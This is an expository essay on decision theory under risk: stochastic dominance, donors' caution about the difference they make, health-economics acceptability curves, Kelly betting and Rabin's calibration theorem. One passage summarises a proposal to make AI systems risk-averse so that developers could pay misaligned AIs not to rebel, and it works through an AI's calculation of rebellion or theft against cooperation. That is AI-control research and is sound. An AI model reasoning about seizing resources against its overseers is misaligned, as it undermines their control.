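
If B now pays a tenth of a unit less on every roll, it still beats A on every roll except six. But A now stochastically dominates B, because B's possible payments are the same as A's, each reduced by a tenth. Unlike choosing by a fixed target or a quantile, choosing the option that will probably turn out better can therefore lead someone to prefer a dominated option.

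The expected benefit of choosing B over A depends only on the two averages, because E[B − A] is always E[B] − E[A], however the outcomes are paired. The chance of benefit can also depend on the pairing when the baseline is uncertain, as it is for a patient who might recover without treatment or a government that might delay an AI system. Calculating that chance then requires knowing which good and bad outcomes would have happened anyway.

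Pairing can still matter to a sensible person if being ahead is part of what they want. A runner in a final, for example, would rather win than run a fast time and come second. In such cases, the amounts alone do not fully describe the outcome. It is less clear that a person trying to do good has a similar reason to care about being ahead of what would have happened otherwise.

### The difference a donor makes

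Donors often say they want to make a difference. In the philosophy paper *On the desire to make a difference* (2022; final version 2024), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues ask whether this is the same as wanting the world to be better. They measure the difference an act makes by comparing its outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

Some donors are averse to risk in the difference they make. In one of the paper's examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is considering two charities, one of which looks slightly more effective on average. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If the two outcomes are independent, splitting the money lowers the chance of achieving nothing to 25% and only slightly reduces the expected good. Another donor, Evie, could fund work to reduce the risk of human extinction, which has a tiny chance of an enormous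 benefit, but she prefers a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. Many real donors have similar preferences and defend them as ordinary caution, like that of investors who diversify.

Greaves and colleagues argue that the comparison with investors fails because investors are cautious about their whole wealth, while these donors are cautious about their own contribution, whatever the state of the world they are adding it to. In the paper's main example, a coin toss affects how well the world goes even if the agent does nothing. In the version below, B's best result is 21, but any figure above 20 would work as well.

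| Act | World's value on heads | World's value on tails | Difference made on heads | Difference made on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none | none |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| B | 10 | 21 | 0 | +21 |

With A, the world's value will be 10 or 20, with equal probability. With B, it will be 10 or 21. B stochastically dominates A, and anybody who cared only about how good the world is would choose it. But A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B is equally likely to make a difference of 21 or none. If a donor's utility is the square root of the difference they make, the expected utility of A is √10, or about 3.16, and that of B is half of √21, or about 2.29. This donor would choose A even if B's 21 were raised to 39.

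The chance of benefit leads to the same mistake, because A is certain to improve on doing nothing and B has only an even chance of doing so. The mistake arises because the baseline depends on the coin, and B helps on tails, when doing nothing would turn out worse. It does not arise when the options are compared with a fixed target.

A donor who maximizes the expected difference avoids the problem, because the same baseline is subtracted from every option and cancels out. The problem arises only when a donor compares each option with doing nothing and is also averse to risk in that difference.

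The second argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. Under the square-root rule, a safe project scores √1.5 = 1.22 and a risky one scores 1, so both choose the safe project and together achieve the equivalent of three lives saved. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain.

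Well-meaning people can also get a bad result because they misjudge what others will do or disagree about the facts. Greaves and colleagues set such cases aside. Rio and Renzo agree on all the probabilities, and neither would choose differently after learning the other's choice. Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat, which means that every stable combination of choices is worse than some other available combination, however chance events turn out. This cannot happen to people who have the same beliefs and all maximize the average of the same utility function.

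Aversion to unknown probabilities can also cause collective defeat. Suppose two people each bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, one on black and the other on red. They can use an urn with equal numbers of black and red balls, where a win saves ten lives, or one with an unknown mixture, where a win saves slightly more. Each may prefer the known odds. But if both bet on the same draw from the unknown urn, one of them is sure to win, so choosing the known urn only lowers the number of lives saved.

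Greaves and colleagues argue that these preferences can't be purely benevolent, but they leave open whether something else, such as the wish for a meaningful life, could justify them. They also admit that the argument about groups is not conclusive, because one could hold that a benevolent trait may lead to avoidable losses when several people have it. The argument from stochastic dominance is stronger, because it involves only one person and options whose only difference, in terms of the world's value, is that one is better.

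### Can caution about making a difference be defended?

Hayley Clatterbuck of the Worldview Investigation Team (WIT) at the research organization Rethink Priorities offered two kinds of defence in 2024, the first of them practical. A donor can make an educated guess about what a gift will add to the world but has almost no idea what the world's total value will be. Caution about the difference a gift makes might therefore be a useful rule of thumb for someone whose real aim is a better world, much as caring for one's own family can be an efficient way to look after people in general.

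This defence works only if donors can recognize when the rule of thumb leads them to a dominated option. Clatterbuck points out that the coin example needs a special background. With the figures above, B dominates A only if, without any intervention, the world would be between 10 and 11 units better on heads than on tails. She thinks the usual choices, such as splitting a donation or giving to malaria prevention, are probably not dominated. If the background is independent of what the donor does, an option can't be dominated by one whose worst outcome is worse.

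That last safeguard works only if the total value of the world has a worst case. Clatterbuck cites work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney on backgrounds so uncertain that very good and very bad extremes remain fairly likely. Under those conditions, an option with a higher average will often stochastically dominate a safer one once the background is added to both, even though neither dominates when the background is known. Clatterbuck also describes a dilemma for cautious donors. The background is so large compared with their gift that they should act almost as if they were risk-neutral if they take it into account, but if they leave it out, they may choose dominated options.

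Clatterbuck's second defence is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. She imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to insect farms although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient. An onlooker might object that the money will almost certainly do nothing. The onlooker has no stake in whether Jane's life is meaningful, so the objection does not seem to come from the self-regarding wish that Greaves and colleagues suspected. Clatterbuck adds that people commonly judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than an equally drunk one who gets home safely, which suggests that they care about what someone actually causes as well as about probabilities. She also suggests that improvement might be good in itself, as when a life that starts badly and ends well seems better than one with the same total happiness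 in the opposite order.

Clatterbuck presents these as suggestions rather than proofs, and they support somewhat different views. The example of the two lives is about improvement over time, whereas a donor makes a difference by improving on what would otherwise have happened. A gift that only slows a decline makes a difference even though things still get worse. The case of Jane is more persuasive, but an onlooker might object because a 1% estimate of this kind is very unreliable. That is a reason to doubt the expected value rather than to care about the chance of success for its own sake.

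A later forum post, *Better difference-making views*, tries to repair the theory. It is sympathetic to this kind of caution but argues that the usual version favours doing nothing. Suppose that acting and not acting each carry a 50% chance of causing a tornado, but in different circumstances, so that the two are equally good for the world. Compared with not acting, acting might prevent a tornado or cause one, and a risk-averse agent gives more weight to causing one. Since almost any act changes who will be struck by bad luck, such an agent could be reluctant to do anything at all.

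One proposed repair uses an S-shaped curve, which gives large differences in either direction less than proportional weight. The prevented tornado and the caused one then cancel out. But because the curve flattens for gains, it does not fix the coin example, where A's certain gain of 10 still outscores an even chance of 21.

Another repair sorts each option's results from worst to best and pairs them in that order, comparing worst with worst and best with best. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 21. The differences from doing nothing are now +10 and +10 for A, and +10 and +11 for B, so B ranks higher. This method always respects stochastic dominance. However, as *Better difference-making views* acknowledges, the result is no longer the difference that the agent would make in any actual circumstance, and measuring that difference was the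 original attraction.

Other proposals give inaction no special role and, for instance, measure each option against every other. These can make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, as happened when X was withdrawn. They can also favour long shots. If an agent must choose between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million, the safe option has a tiny chance of leaving 999,999 more people dead than the long shot would. A risk-averse agent may give that possibility so much weight that they choose the long shot, which is an odd result for a theory that began as a defence of donors like Evie. Of these repairs, only sorting reliably removes the conflict with stochastic dominance, and it does so by abandoning the comparison that caused the conflict.

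### Acceptability curves

Health services face a practical version of the same question when trials leave it uncertain which treatment is better value for money. They have argued for decades about whether to adopt the treatment most likely to be cost-effective or the one with the highest expected net benefit.

Analysts usually present the chance that one option turns out better than another as a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which Ben van Hout and three co-authors introduced in 1994. They use trial data to simulate many plausible pairs of values for a treatment's average extra cost and average extra health. They then choose a price for health and calculate the share of pairs in which the treatment is worth its cost. For example, a pair in which the treatment adds a tenth of a quality-adjusted life-year for £3,000 counts in the treatment's favour at any price above £30,000 per quality-adjusted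 life-year. Repeating the calculation at each price gives the curve.

According to OHE's *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), the curve solved a technical problem for statisticians, who had struggled to put sensible margins of error around a ratio of cost to health gain when the gain might be zero. It also gave policymakers an easy-to-read figure, and official guidelines in Britain and the United States now include it. In a typical example, *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)* reports a probability of about 20% that a combination of heart pumps is worth its cost if a quality-adjusted life-year is worth €50,000, and about 73% if such a year is worth €100,000.

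Such a curve can be a poor guide to what to adopt, as an invented example with four drugs shows. Doctors know that a disease has one of three equally likely causes, but they don't know which. Three specialized drugs each add one quality-adjusted life-year if they match the cause and nothing otherwise. A general drug adds 0.9 quality-adjusted life-years whatever the cause. All four drugs cost the same.

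| Treatment | Average gain in years | Chance of being the best | Average shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialized drug | 0.33 | 33% | 0.67 |
| General drug | 0.9 | 0% | 0.1 |

The general drug is much the best on average, but it never turns out to be the best option. Its acceptability curve would therefore be flat at zero, whatever price is placed on health. Yet it would win every comparison with a single rival, because it beats each specialized drug two times in three. Comparing all the drugs at once and comparing them in pairs thus lead to opposite conclusions about which will probably do best. Adding more specialized drugs would not change the general drug's average.

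Health economists have developed graphs that avoid this problem. The acceptability frontier marks the treatment with the highest expected net benefit at each price and shows its probability of being cost-effective. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty in a Multiple-Strategies Cost-Effectiveness* also illustrates expected loss curves, which plot the quantity in the last column above, in money. The treatment with the smallest expected loss is always the one with the highest expected benefit, because every treatment's shortfall is measured from the same best result.

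### The irrelevance of inference

Regulators and doctors often apply a stricter rule than choosing the treatment most likely to be better. They refuse to adopt a new treatment until its advantage is statistically significant, which usually means that the chance of error must be small, such as 5% or less. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that such thresholds are arbitrary and that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain its advantage.

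Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, applied the argument to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Using a model, they estimated that at $50,000 per quality-adjusted life-year and over 210 weeks, the drug had an average net benefit of $1,220 per patient and a 68% chance of being cost-effective. A 32% chance of error is too high to pass any conventional test, so the usual rule would keep patients on the existing care. That would give up the expected net benefit, which totals over a billion dollars for the roughly 872,000 present and future American patients whom they expected the choice to affect.

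A health service can't avoid choosing, because declining the new drug means keeping the old care, which has a 68% chance of being the worse option. A loss from wrongly keeping the old care is as real as a loss from wrongly adopting the new drug, and Claxton and colleagues regard the order in which the two arrived as a historical accident.

In *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Dakin and Wordsworth describe a fertility trial that compared insemination with waiting. Insemination led to six more births per hundred women, a difference that was not statistically significant, and cost £5,604 per additional birth. Analysts who treated "not significant" as "no difference" would recommend waiting because it is cheaper, but those who used the averages would recommend insemination because earlier surveys had found that people valued such a birth at £10,000 or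 more.

Claxton and colleagues accept that a decision maker may have legitimate concerns besides money and years of life, including fairness, attitudes to risk and rare catastrophes. They would include these in the measure of benefit and then average that measure. This is a reasonable reply, though much of the disagreement then becomes one about what to measure. Their argument is still an objection to significance thresholds, which ignore the size of the possible gains and losses.

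### When doubt is a reason to gather evidence

Doubt that should not affect which treatment to use today may still be a good reason to do more research. The most that research could be worth is the expected value of perfect information. If Bᵢ is the net benefit of treatment i, this value is

E[max Bᵢ] − max E[Bᵢ].

The first term is the average result for someone who always learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the average result of the treatment that looks best now. In the example of the four drugs, the terms are 1 and 0.9, so learning the cause of the disease would add a tenth of a year per patient. One of the other drugs is certain to be better than the general drug, but choosing the general drug loses only that tenth of a year on average.

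The chance of error is also a poor guide to the value of research. If choosing one treatment has a 40% chance of being wrong by $10, the expected loss is $4. If choosing another has a 1% chance of being wrong by $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000. An acceptability curve would show a 60% chance that the first choice is right and a 99% chance for the second, yet the second has the stronger case for another trial because its expected loss is larger.

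For donepezil, perfect information would have been worth about $390 per patient, or $339 million in total. The existing trial had lasted only 24 weeks, and the estimate of how long the drug would keep working came from the opinions of 13 experts. Claxton and colleagues calculated that settling how long it works would have been worth up to $270 million, compared with $36 million for better data on patients' quality of life. This suggested a longer trial, not just a larger one. These figures are upper limits because no real trial gives perfect information, and a trial is worthwhile only if the expected value of its information exceeds its cost.

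Adoption and research are harder to separate when a decision is expensive to reverse. Claxton and colleagues limit their rule to cases without substantial sunk costs or irreversible effects. Dakin and Wordsworth discuss a trial of steroid sprays for 217 children with glue ear, in which the sprays cost £347 for each additional child cured. If a cure is worth £1,000, the averages favour adoption. But the chance that the sprays improved the cure rate at all was no more than 65%, and the children on steroids had slightly fewer quality-adjusted life-years. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that it might be right to allow the sprays only in further research, given the costs of introducing a treatment and then withdrawing it.

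This exception adds the option of waiting to learn more and compares its expected benefit with that of adopting now. The choice still depends on expected benefit, not on which option will probably turn out better. Waiting can be the better choice even if adopting now would be beneficial on average, because a service that waits can still adopt later, while one that has already adopted may be unable to recover its costs.

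### The share of patients who gain

A statement that a treatment has a 70% chance of being better may express doubt about the average effect, as acceptability curves do, or it may mean that 70% of patients do better on it. More data would move the first figure towards 0% or 100% but would not change the second, which is a fact about the patients. For a treatment like the one described earlier, which helps most patients but has a negative average net benefit, enough data would bring the acceptability curve down to zero at the price of health in question, even though most patients would still gain.

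Willan (2001), in *On the probability of cost-effectiveness using data from randomized clinical trials*, proposed reporting the share of patients who gain, because he thought policymakers were already misreading acceptability curves as showing this share. To estimate it, he compared each patient on the new treatment with each patient on the old one and counted how often the first did better. His example was a prostate cancer trial with cost data for 61 patients on a new combination of drugs and 53 on the standard treatment, which gave 3,233 comparisons. Willan did not intend the share to replace the usual analysis, and he noted that maximizing the number of patients who gain need not maximize net benefit.

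O'Hagan and Stevens replied that no trial of this kind can reveal the share, because no patient receives both treatments. The share again depends on how the results are paired. Suppose that net benefit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under both treatments, with an average of 0 under the old one and 1 under the new. If every patient does exactly 1 better on the new treatment, 100% gain. If the patients who do best on one treatment do worst on the other, 69% gain. Willan's method assumes that the two results are unrelated, which gives 76%. The share could be as low as 38%, because the two curves overlap by 62% and that proportion of patients could do equally well on either treatment.

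The average gain is 1 in all these cases, and researchers can estimate it from a trial without knowing the pairing. That estimate is enough for a service that must give everyone the same treatment. The pairing matters if doctors can learn to predict who will gain. In the case where 69% do better on the new treatment, giving it only to them would raise the average gain from 1 to about 1.4. If every patient gains exactly 1, there is nobody to exclude, so research into who benefits would not raise the average gain.

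## How risk aversion changes the chance of benefit a chooser needs

A person who maximizes expected utility still needs to know how likely a gamble is to succeed. For a gamble with one good outcome and one bad one, the break-even chance is the lowest chance of success at which that person would accept it. More risk-averse people have a higher break-even chance for the same gamble. Some people will accept almost any chance of success if the prize is large enough, while others will refuse a poor chance however large the prize.

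### The break-even chance

Suppose a gamble leads to the good outcome with probability p and to the bad one otherwise, and that declining it leaves the chooser where they are now. The gamble is worth taking if

p × u(good) + (1 − p) × u(bad) ≥ u(now).

Solving for p gives the break-even chance:

p* = (u(now) − u(bad)) / (u(good) − u(bad)).

The top of the fraction is the utility the chooser would lose if the gamble went badly. The bottom is the difference in utility between the good and bad outcomes, which equals that loss plus the gain from success. The break-even chance is therefore 50% if the loss and gain are equal, and 75% if the loss is three times the gain.

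The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday lottery example, in the first section, uses the same calculation in reverse to find the utility of Bangkok from a break-even chance of three quarters.

For a risk-neutral person, gamble A (+10 or −200) breaks even at a 200/210, or 95.2%, chance of benefit, so its actual chance of 90% is too low. Gamble B (+200 or −10) breaks even at 4.8%, which is below its actual chance of 10%. For someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 250, the break-even chances rise to 97.6% for A and 6.5% for B.

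Risk aversion changes the break-even chance more when the stake is large. The table gives the break-even chance for a person who would lose half their wealth if the gamble failed.

| Wealth after success | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times present wealth | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 times | 5.3% | 23% | 52.6% | 75.2% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 13% | 50.3% | 75.0% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.00005% | 4.8% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

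### A floor that no prize can lower

The last two columns of the table soon stop falling because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the utility of wealth x is −1/x. If present wealth is 1, its utility is −1, half of it has utility −2, and even the largest fortune has a utility below 0. Losing half therefore lowers utility by 1 and winning raises it by less than 1, so the chance of winning must be above 50%. At γ = 3, utility is −1/(2x²). Losing half then lowers utility by 1.5 and winning raises it by less than 0.5, so the chance must be above 75%.

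In general, if γ is above 1 and the bad outcome leaves a fraction b of present wealth, the chance of success must be higher than

1 − b^(γ−1).

A person with γ = 2 needs a chance of benefit above 10% to risk a tenth of their wealth, and above 90% to risk nine tenths.

Linear and logarithmic utility have no upper limit, so the required chance of success falls towards zero as the prize grows. With logarithmic utility it falls very slowly. For example, a person risking half their wealth would accept a 1% chance of success only if the prize multiplied their wealth by at least 2^99, a number with 30 digits.

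A ceiling can also matter for small sums. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, cites Hansson's example of a person who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing, and whose attitude to such bets does not change with wealth. This person would choose the sure $7 over any lottery with less than about a 38% chance of winning (Rabin rounds this to 40%), even if the prize were a billion dollars.

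That seems too timid, but having no ceiling is also awkward, because any chance of success, however small, is then worth accepting if the prize is large enough. A ceiling is more plausible when the prize is one person's comfort than when it is the number of lives saved, since the millionth life seems to matter as much as the first.

If the bad outcome leaves the chooser with nothing and γ is 1 or more, no chance of benefit short of certainty is enough, because the utility of zero wealth is minus infinity. The formula implies that such a person would refuse to risk everything even at odds of a trillion to one in their favour. Few people behave like this, and the usual premises for expected utility theory rule it out.

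### Why the chance alone is not enough

One traditional argument for maximizing expected utility is that it gives good results in the long run. Over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average utility per round will very probably be close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, the results of repeated choices often affect one another, and a very probable result is still not certain. The argument also relies on a high chance of a good result, although the question is how much weight such a chance deserves.

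The other main argument applies to single choices. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet the conditions of ordering, continuity and independence can be described as maximizing expected utility.

Ordering means that the chooser can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons never form a cycle. Picking whichever option will probably turn out better violates this condition, as Samuelson's cycle showed. Choosing by the chance of beating a fixed baseline meets all three conditions, because it amounts to maximizing expected utility with the step function described earlier. But it suits only a person who thinks that all gains are equally good and all losses equally bad.

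For everyone else, choosing by the chance of benefit alone violates independence. Under this condition, a person who prefers one prize to another should also prefer a lottery that offers the first prize to an otherwise identical lottery that offers the second. Someone who would rather have 200 than 10 should therefore choose a 90% chance of winning 200, with a 10% chance of losing 200, over gamble A. But the chance of benefit is 90% in both cases, so a person who looked only at that chance would be indifferent.

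Continuity rules out ranking lotteries by the chance of benefit and using the size of the gain only to break ties. It requires that, for any three outcomes, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are +10, +1 and −200. Under the tie-breaking rule, a sure 10 is better than a sure 1. But a mixture of 10 and −200 with even a one-in-a-billion chance of −200 is worse than the sure 1, because a gain is no longer certain. No mixture is exactly as good as the sure 1, so the chooser has no break-even chance.

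Some people reject continuity because they think no probability of winning $10 could justify a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite a very small risk of being killed by a car. Completeness, the part of ordering that requires every pair of options to be comparable, is also open to doubt, because it isn't obvious that everyone must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with helping two more people reach the age of sixty. Independence is controversial too, and some rules outside expected utility theory do not require it.

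Accepting all the conditions does not settle how cautious to be. They only require people to take the sizes of the gain and the loss into account consistently. A person with γ = 0 and a person with γ = 2 can both satisfy them, although the first would risk half their wealth for a 6% chance of a tenfold gain and the second would want a chance of almost 53%.

### When only the chance is left to compare

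Chance of success and expected utility rank gambles in roughly the same order if every good outcome has a utility close to the ceiling and every bad outcome is equally bad. If the ceiling is 1 and the bad outcomes have utility 0, a gamble's expected utility is roughly its chance of success. The chooser can then compare two gambles by their chances alone, even if one prize is a million times larger than the other.

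Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using this effect as a safety measure. Its aim is to make AI systems care less and less about additional resources, so that developers could afford to pay a system with unwanted goals not to rebel. In its main example, the AI's utility for w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

By this formula, $100 is worth 0.63 and $394 is worth 0.98, so the rest of the universe can add only 0.02. The AI thinks that an attempt to seize vast resources has a 50% chance of success and that, if it cooperates, there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promised. A failed rebellion or a broken promise would leave it with nothing. Rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.50, and cooperating for $394 has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or about 0.5001, so the AI chooses to cooperate.

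If the AI thought payment was 60% likely, about $180 would be enough. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough, because the payment can't be worth more than the ceiling. Forethought therefore concludes that such AIs would cooperate roughly when they think they are more likely to be paid than to win. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want about 98% of the universe.

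Making the AI more risk-averse does not always make it safer. If the coefficient in the utility formula were 1 instead of 0.01, even $10 would give the AI almost the maximum possible utility. The AI would then rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

Comparing chances is also not enough when some bad outcomes are much worse than others. Forethought describes an AI whose utility function, like the one in the example, has an upper limit but no lower limit. The AI wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. It would refuse a gamble that was almost certain to benefit it, however many blue paperclips it could gain, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

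### A hundred bets for a man who refuses one

Samuelson's colleague refused to bet on a single coin toss because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he expected the law of averages to favor him over a hundred tosses. Those hundred bets would win him $5,000 on average, and Rabin puts the chance of losing more than $1,000 at 1 in 62,000.

Samuelson's theorem implies that he can't consistently accept the hundred bets if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach while taking them.

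To see why, imagine that the colleague has played 99 rounds and can decide whether to play the last. Whatever happened in those rounds, his wealth is still within the range where he would always refuse the bet. Stopping at 99 is therefore better for him than playing 100. By the same reasoning, 98 rounds are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The law of averages does not help him in the way he supposed, because the total becomes more spread out with more tosses, even though the average result per toss probably settles near $50. The standard deviation of the total grows from $150 for one toss to $1,500 for a hundred, and the worst possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson compared this with an insurance company that doubles its largest possible loss by insuring twice as many ships. Each of the company's owners becomes safer only if the company also divides the risk among more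 owners.

Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking $1 to win $2. Together these would gain $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $15, and would lose $100 at worst. If the stakes are small enough, anyone with a smooth utility curve will accept a favourable bet, because a very short piece of the curve is almost straight.

The theorem's weak point is its condition that the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during a hundred tosses, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if the bet became acceptable at higher levels of wealth and losses at lower levels were not infinitely painful. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting such a series is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

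Suppose, for example, that the colleague's utility function has a bend at his present wealth, so that he counts every dollar below it four times as heavily as every dollar above it.

| Number of tosses | Expected utility, compared with declining |
|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × 200 − ½ × 400 = −100 |
| 2 | ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 800 = −50 |
| 3 | ⅛ × 600 + ⅜ × 300 − ⅛ × 1,200 = +37.5 |

He would refuse one or two tosses, as the real colleague did, but accept three or a hundred. The theorem doesn't apply to him because he would take another toss once he was $200 ahead.

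Economists usually assume a smoother curve, with people gradually becoming more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that this assumption does not justify the colleague's choices. With γ = 2, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one toss, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. People who are too poor to accept one bet would therefore refuse several as well. These calculations leave out any series that could use up all of a person's wealth.

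With $10,001, just enough to survive a hundred losses, the colleague would refuse the single bet only if his γ were above 48 and accept the hundred only if it were below about 8.5, so no single γ fits both answers. Whelan suspects that his refusal of the single bet is the strange answer. Whelan also mentions Gollier's result that the freedom to stop at any time can make a series attractive to someone who would refuse one bet. But the colleague can hardly have relied on this, since someone who may stop early can't count on the law of averages.

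### Staking everything, and the growth rate

The colleague's stakes were fixed, so his gains and losses would have been added together. If a gambler stakes everything in every round, the gains and losses multiply instead, and repeating a favourable bet can make ruin almost certain.

For example, a gambler might stake all their money each round on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it. Average wealth grows by 2% a round, so after ten rounds it is 22% higher than at the start (1.02^10). But the chance of having anything left is only about 0.1% (0.51^10), or one in 840, and a gambler who does would have 1,024 times their original wealth. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticizes a textbook by Chernoff and Moses for recommending that people repeat any game many times if it is favourable on average. A risk-neutral person would play every round of this game, while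 someone with γ of 1 or more would not play even once.

According to *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, this kind of ruin led John Kelly to propose in 1956 that gamblers maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth instead of its average. In a double-or-nothing game with a chance p of winning, *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives the Kelly stake as a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. With a 51% chance of winning, the gambler stakes only 2% of their wealth each round. Average wealth then grows by 0.04% a round, but no run of losses can reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

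Maximizing the growth rate is the same as maximizing expected logarithmic utility. Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who follows any significantly different strategy. As Ross recounts, some people concluded from this that any other strategy would be irrational.

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepted that the Kelly bettor is virtually certain to finish ahead but denied that this makes the Kelly stake right for everyone. That argument, like his 1963 axiom, ignores the size of the gains and losses. For anyone whose γ is constant but not 1, the Kelly stake is wrong however long the series.

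Suppose each round is an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. The best stake is 38% of wealth at γ = 0.5, 20% (the Kelly stake) at γ = 1 and 10% at γ = 2, whether there are ten rounds or ten million. At γ = 2, a person would even find a series at the Kelly stake no better than not playing. Utility is then −1/x, and each round multiplies the average of 1/x by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1,

so expected utility never changes. Yet after a thousand rounds, the median Kelly bettor would have more than 500 million times their original wealth, and fewer than one in a thousand would have lost money.

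In this example, very rare unlucky runs cancel out the likely fortune. The chance of losing at least half the rounds is about one in ten billion, and doing so would leave at most about a billionth of the starting sum. Samuelson's logic is correct, but the example gives reason to doubt that anyone's γ stays at 2 down to a billionth of their wealth. Samuelson found that no fixed betting fraction is best if utility has both a ceiling and a finite value at zero wealth. The ideal bettor would then usually take more risk than Kelly recommends when poor and less when rich.

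Ziemba (2016), who defends the Kelly method, agrees in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* that it maximizes only logarithmic utility and that even a long series of good bets can end badly. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets each. Every bettor started with 1,000, and each unit staked returned 1.14 on average.

| Stake | Median final wealth | Worst final wealth | Runs that ended ahead |
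|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 17,269 | 18 | 87.0% |
| Half of Kelly | 8,043 | 145 | 95.4% |

Ziemba still thinks that the method is valuable, and he regards half Kelly as a good compromise between growth and security.

The long run in which Kelly betting does best may also be too long to be useful, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows for risky business ventures and speculative shares. In the game with a 51% chance of winning, someone staking 2% would need over 100,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone staking 1%. *Optimal Betting* (2025) adds that errors in estimating the odds can lead people to bet too much and ruin themselves. A gambler who mistook the 51% chance for 53% would stake 6% and probably lose money over a long series. The risk of such errors is a practical reason to bet less than Kelly recommends, even for someone with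 logarithmic utility.

### Can curved utility explain caution about small bets?

Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Expected utility theory can explain this only by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are richer. Rabin's calibration theorem shows that this explanation fits badly, because it implies that anyone who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

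For a person who refuses the small bet, gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away. The dollars just above present wealth are therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as those just below it. Because the utility curve never gets steeper, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. If the person would keep refusing the bet as they became richer, the value of an extra dollar would fall by at least another 1/11 with each additional $210. An extra dollar would then be worth at most 39% as much to them when they were $2,100 richer, and less than 1% as much when they were $10,500 richer.

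At this rate, even an unlimited gain adds only a limited amount of utility. This limit follows from the repeated refusals and is not an assumption of the theorem. Because of it, the break-even chance cannot fall below a certain minimum, however large the possible gain. For a possible loss of $1,000, that minimum is above 50%.

The same problem appears with constant γ. A person with $300,000 would refuse the $100 bet only if their γ were above about 270. They would also refuse to risk $3,000 (1% of their wealth) for a prize of any size unless the chance of winning was at least 93%. At γ = 2, the break-even chance for the $100 bet is 47.64%, almost the same as the 47.62% for a risk-neutral person.

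Rabin also has a version of the theorem for a limited range of wealth, which answers the objection that the theorem, like Samuelson's, relies on a refusal at every level of wealth. If a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth was below $350,000, then with $340,000 they would refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. A bend in the curve exactly at present wealth would avoid this result, because the person would accept the small bet at other levels, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if everyone's curve had its bend exactly at their present wealth.

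The bend makes more sense if it is always at the person's current position, even when that position changes. Rabin prefers this explanation, called loss aversion, in which people give losses from their current position more weight than gains. A loss-averse person could refuse one of Samuelson's bets and accept a hundred pooled together. Rabin adds that people often judge bets one at a time, so they might refuse the same bet on each of a hundred days even though they would accept all hundred at once.

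Other economists have defended expected utility theory by arguing that it does not require outcomes to be levels of lifetime wealth. If people apply it to the income from each bet instead, refusing a small bet need not imply anything absurd about large ones. Critics respond that measuring gains and losses from the current position is the central idea of prospect theory, so this defence gives up what they mean by expected utility. The disagreement is partly about names, but it matters to people who want a consistent rule, because someone who starts again from zero for each bet can treat two routes to the same final wealth differently.

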